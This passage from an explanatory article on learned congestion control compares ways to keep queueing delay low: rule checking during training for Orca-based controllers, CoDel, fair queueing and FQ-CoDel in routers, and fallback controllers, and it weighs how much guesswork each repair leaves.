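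- If delay has been at least 0.75 in all recent steps, don't increase the window.
- If delay has been at most 0.25 in all recent steps, don't decrease it.

The verifier passes a whole interval of delays through the neural network at once and calculates a range that must contain every possible change to the window. If that range runs from −6 to +2 packets when delay is high, three quarters of it satisfies the rule, so the controller scores 0.75. This score gives training more information than a pass or fail would.

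Orca's ordinary reward is a form of power and includes delay, but that wasn't enough. As training raised the reward, Orca's score on the rules fell. Adding the verifier's score reversed this without much loss of ordinary reward. On links with variable capacity, Yang and colleagues found that the resulting controller's 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38 per cent below Orca's with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, and 29 to 78 per cent below it with a buffer of five. The controller's bandwidth use fell most on variable links with deep buffers, by 7.5 per cent.

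The controller was certified to obey the rule for high delay in only 50 to 66 per cent of steps. This was two to four times Orca's share, and the controller may have obeyed the rule in some of the remaining steps without the verifier being able to prove it. Training ran at about a fifth of Orca's speed. Increasing the weight on the rules from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delay by a further 42 per cent but reduced the use of capacity by 10 per cent, so the designer still had to trade delay against capacity use.

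A sender could follow the rule for high delay perfectly and still keep the queue full, as with the similar property for Aurora. Yang and colleagues' method can't check whether the queue eventually drains, because it has no model of how the network responds to a sequence of actions.

Canopy's improvement over Orca also did not appear in the later CCLab tests, where its queues were much longer than Orca's. Those tests used different links and possibly different trained versions, so they don't directly contradict the original results. But a team that wants low delay on its own links would have to measure delay there.

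### Limits in the router

A router can limit delay without knowing anything about the sender's reward. CoDel, which Kathleen Nichols and Van Jacobson introduced in 2012, measures how long each packet waits in the queue. After a short burst, the queue soon drains and packets pass quickly again. CoDel therefore looks at the shortest wait in each 100 ms interval. If even that wait exceeds 5 ms, there is a standing queue, and CoDel discards a packet. While the problem lasts, it shortens the interval after each discard to 71 ms, 58 ms, 50 ms and so on, dividing 100 ms by the square root of the number of discards.

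This works well with CUBIC, which slows down after each loss. In the 100 Mbps example, three window cuts in a row shorten the queue from 60 ms to less than 1 ms, if we ignore the window's growth between cuts.

CoDel is less effective when a sender tolerates loss. With its default utility, Allegro tolerates nearly 5 per cent loss, or 417 packets per second on this link. CoDel starts by dropping about 10 packets per second and takes more than eight seconds to reach 417. Until the sender responds, the buffer can stay full, delaying all traffic that shares it.

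Fair queueing protects other users even from a sender that ignores packet loss. Each connection has its own queue, so an upload's backlog delays only the upload's own packets. On the 10 Mbps uplink, a packet from a 3 Mbps call waits at most about 1.2 ms while the router finishes sending an upload packet, compared with 600 ms in a full shared queue, so the upload's reward can omit delay without harming the call.

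This protection depends on the number of connections. With one upload, the call's fair share is 5 Mbps, which is more than it needs. If the backup software opens four connections, each of the five, including the call, gets 2 Mbps, and the call's own queue starts to grow.

FQ-CoDel combines fair queueing with CoDel and briefly gives new connections priority, so that short exchanges finish quickly. The router software OpenWrt has used it by default since 2014. But it works only on the device where the queue forms. If the long queue is in a modem beyond the router, the router has to send slightly more slowly than the modem can, so that packets wait in the router's queues instead. The sender's designer usually controls neither the router nor the modem. In 2022 Dave Täht, who helped develop the Linux version, found that several products departed from the design, including Apple's, which had fair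 queueing but not CoDel.

### Fallback controllers

A designer who can't change the router can at least limit what the learned controller does. Cohen and colleagues added "emergency brakes" to Vivace. The sender cuts its rate sharply if loss exceeds about 10 per cent, if delay is excessive, or if it sends much faster than data arrives. The cloud software also returns to safe settings if its reward stays below average or loss and delay are unusually high.

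A fallback works only if its trigger detects the delay that a full queue causes. A reward that omits delay can't serve as the trigger because it doesn't fall when the queue fills. Comparing delay with its usual level also fails if the controller has kept the queue full from the start, because 600 ms then looks normal. A fixed threshold in milliseconds avoids this problem, but it may trigger the fallback unnecessarily on a path where delay is high even without a queue.

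The fallback controller needs testing too. Engineers often choose CUBIC because they understand it. Falling back to it would protect against erratic behaviour but still leave a long queue. Orca's use of CUBIC offers less protection than a real fallback because Orca's neural network can override CUBIC's window at any time. Yang and colleagues recorded a case where CUBIC suggested a window of more than 100 packets on a link with little queueing, and Orca repeatedly cut it to fewer than 50.

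### Whether every repair adds another guess

Much of this supports a sceptical view of reward design, because every new term needs a weight and every measure is a new proxy that can fail. Astraea's reward has five weights, and later drone researchers had to add a third penalty to the two in CAPS. Compira's surrogate approximates TikTok's scores, which themselves only approximate what viewers want.

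The repairs differ in how many guesses they leave, and in whether they protect a caller from someone else's upload:

| Repair | What someone still has to choose | Protection from someone else's sender |
|---|---|---|
| Delay limit with a multiplier | The limit, the statistic and the step size | None |
| Weights as an input | A weight for each measure and application | None |
| Rules checked in training | The rules, their thresholds and their weight | None |
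| CoDel | A target delay and an interval | Good if that sender slows down after losses |
| Fair queueing | How to divide traffic into queues | Good on that link, up to the call's fair share |

Setting a hard limit on delay takes less guesswork than choosing a weight for it. A designer can base a limit such as 20 ms on what calls and games need, without deciding how much throughput to give up for each millisecond saved, and anyone can check afterwards whether a link met it. Fair queueing takes even less guesswork, because the router doesn't have to distinguish a call from a backup. Hard limits and fair queueing are therefore usually a better first step than another weighted term, if someone controls the bottleneck and can install them there.

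These methods still cover only the objectives that designers specify. Fair queueing, for example, does nothing about energy use or the cost of data. If a phone's controller has to keep 99 per cent of a call's packets under 20 ms and is free to send duplicates, it might send every packet twice. This could help it meet the limit on a lossy mobile link, but it would use up the owner's monthly data allowance twice as fast.
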